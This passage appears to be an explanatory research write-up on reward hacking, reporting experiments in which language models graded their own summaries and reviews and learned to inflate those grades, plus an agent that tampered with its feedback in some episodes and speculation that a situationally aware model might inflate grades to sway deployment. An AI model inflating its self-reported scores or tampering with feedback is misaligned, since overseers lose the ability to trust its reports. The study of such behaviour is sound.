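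On summaries, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, against 0.20 in the control condition. Accuracy here measures overlap with a reference summary, so 0.20 doesn't mean that one summary in five was correct. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy:

| Task | Reward ignores the grade | Grade is the reward |
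|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Film reviews | About zero or below | 0.20 |

Both conditions used the same grading prompt, so the best estimate of what the link to reward adds is the difference between the columns, which is about 0.37 for summaries and at least 0.2 for reviews. The 0.55 is overconfidence that appears even without that link. Training without the link doesn't correct it, because the model isn't penalised for a false grade.

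Inflated grades didn't always come with poor work, as Mistral overstated its grades while keeping an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat doing the task and inflating the grade as additional sources of reward. They also caution that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly. They don't report how many training runs each figure is based on, so it is hard to judge how much of a difference could be due to chance.

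The experiment shows that models learn to raise a number when they are rewarded for it. It is weaker evidence that the models preferred a recorded score to good work. In the self-grade condition, the quality of a summary affected the reward only if it affected the grade, so a model that learned to write "1" every time was doing what its training reinforced. To test for a preference, researchers would have to train a model while its score and its achievements agreed, then make it choose between them, as when the stamp collector chooses between a stamp and extra points on its counter.

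Feedback alone doesn't determine what a system pursues. Uesato and colleagues used Q-learning to train two versions of a decoupled agent on the same ratings. The agent asks more often about actions it already favours, so it updates its estimates for those actions more often. The version that corrected for this imbalance tampered in 12% of episodes, compared with 19% for the version that didn't. The researchers conclude that working out which function a system optimises, if any, requires looking at the learning algorithm as well as the feedback.

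Even a clear preference for high grades could have more than one explanation. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades when they don't affect its reward, because the grades could influence whether people deploy it. Similarly, a realist factory program would falsify its records if a supplier gave it real paperclips for full records.
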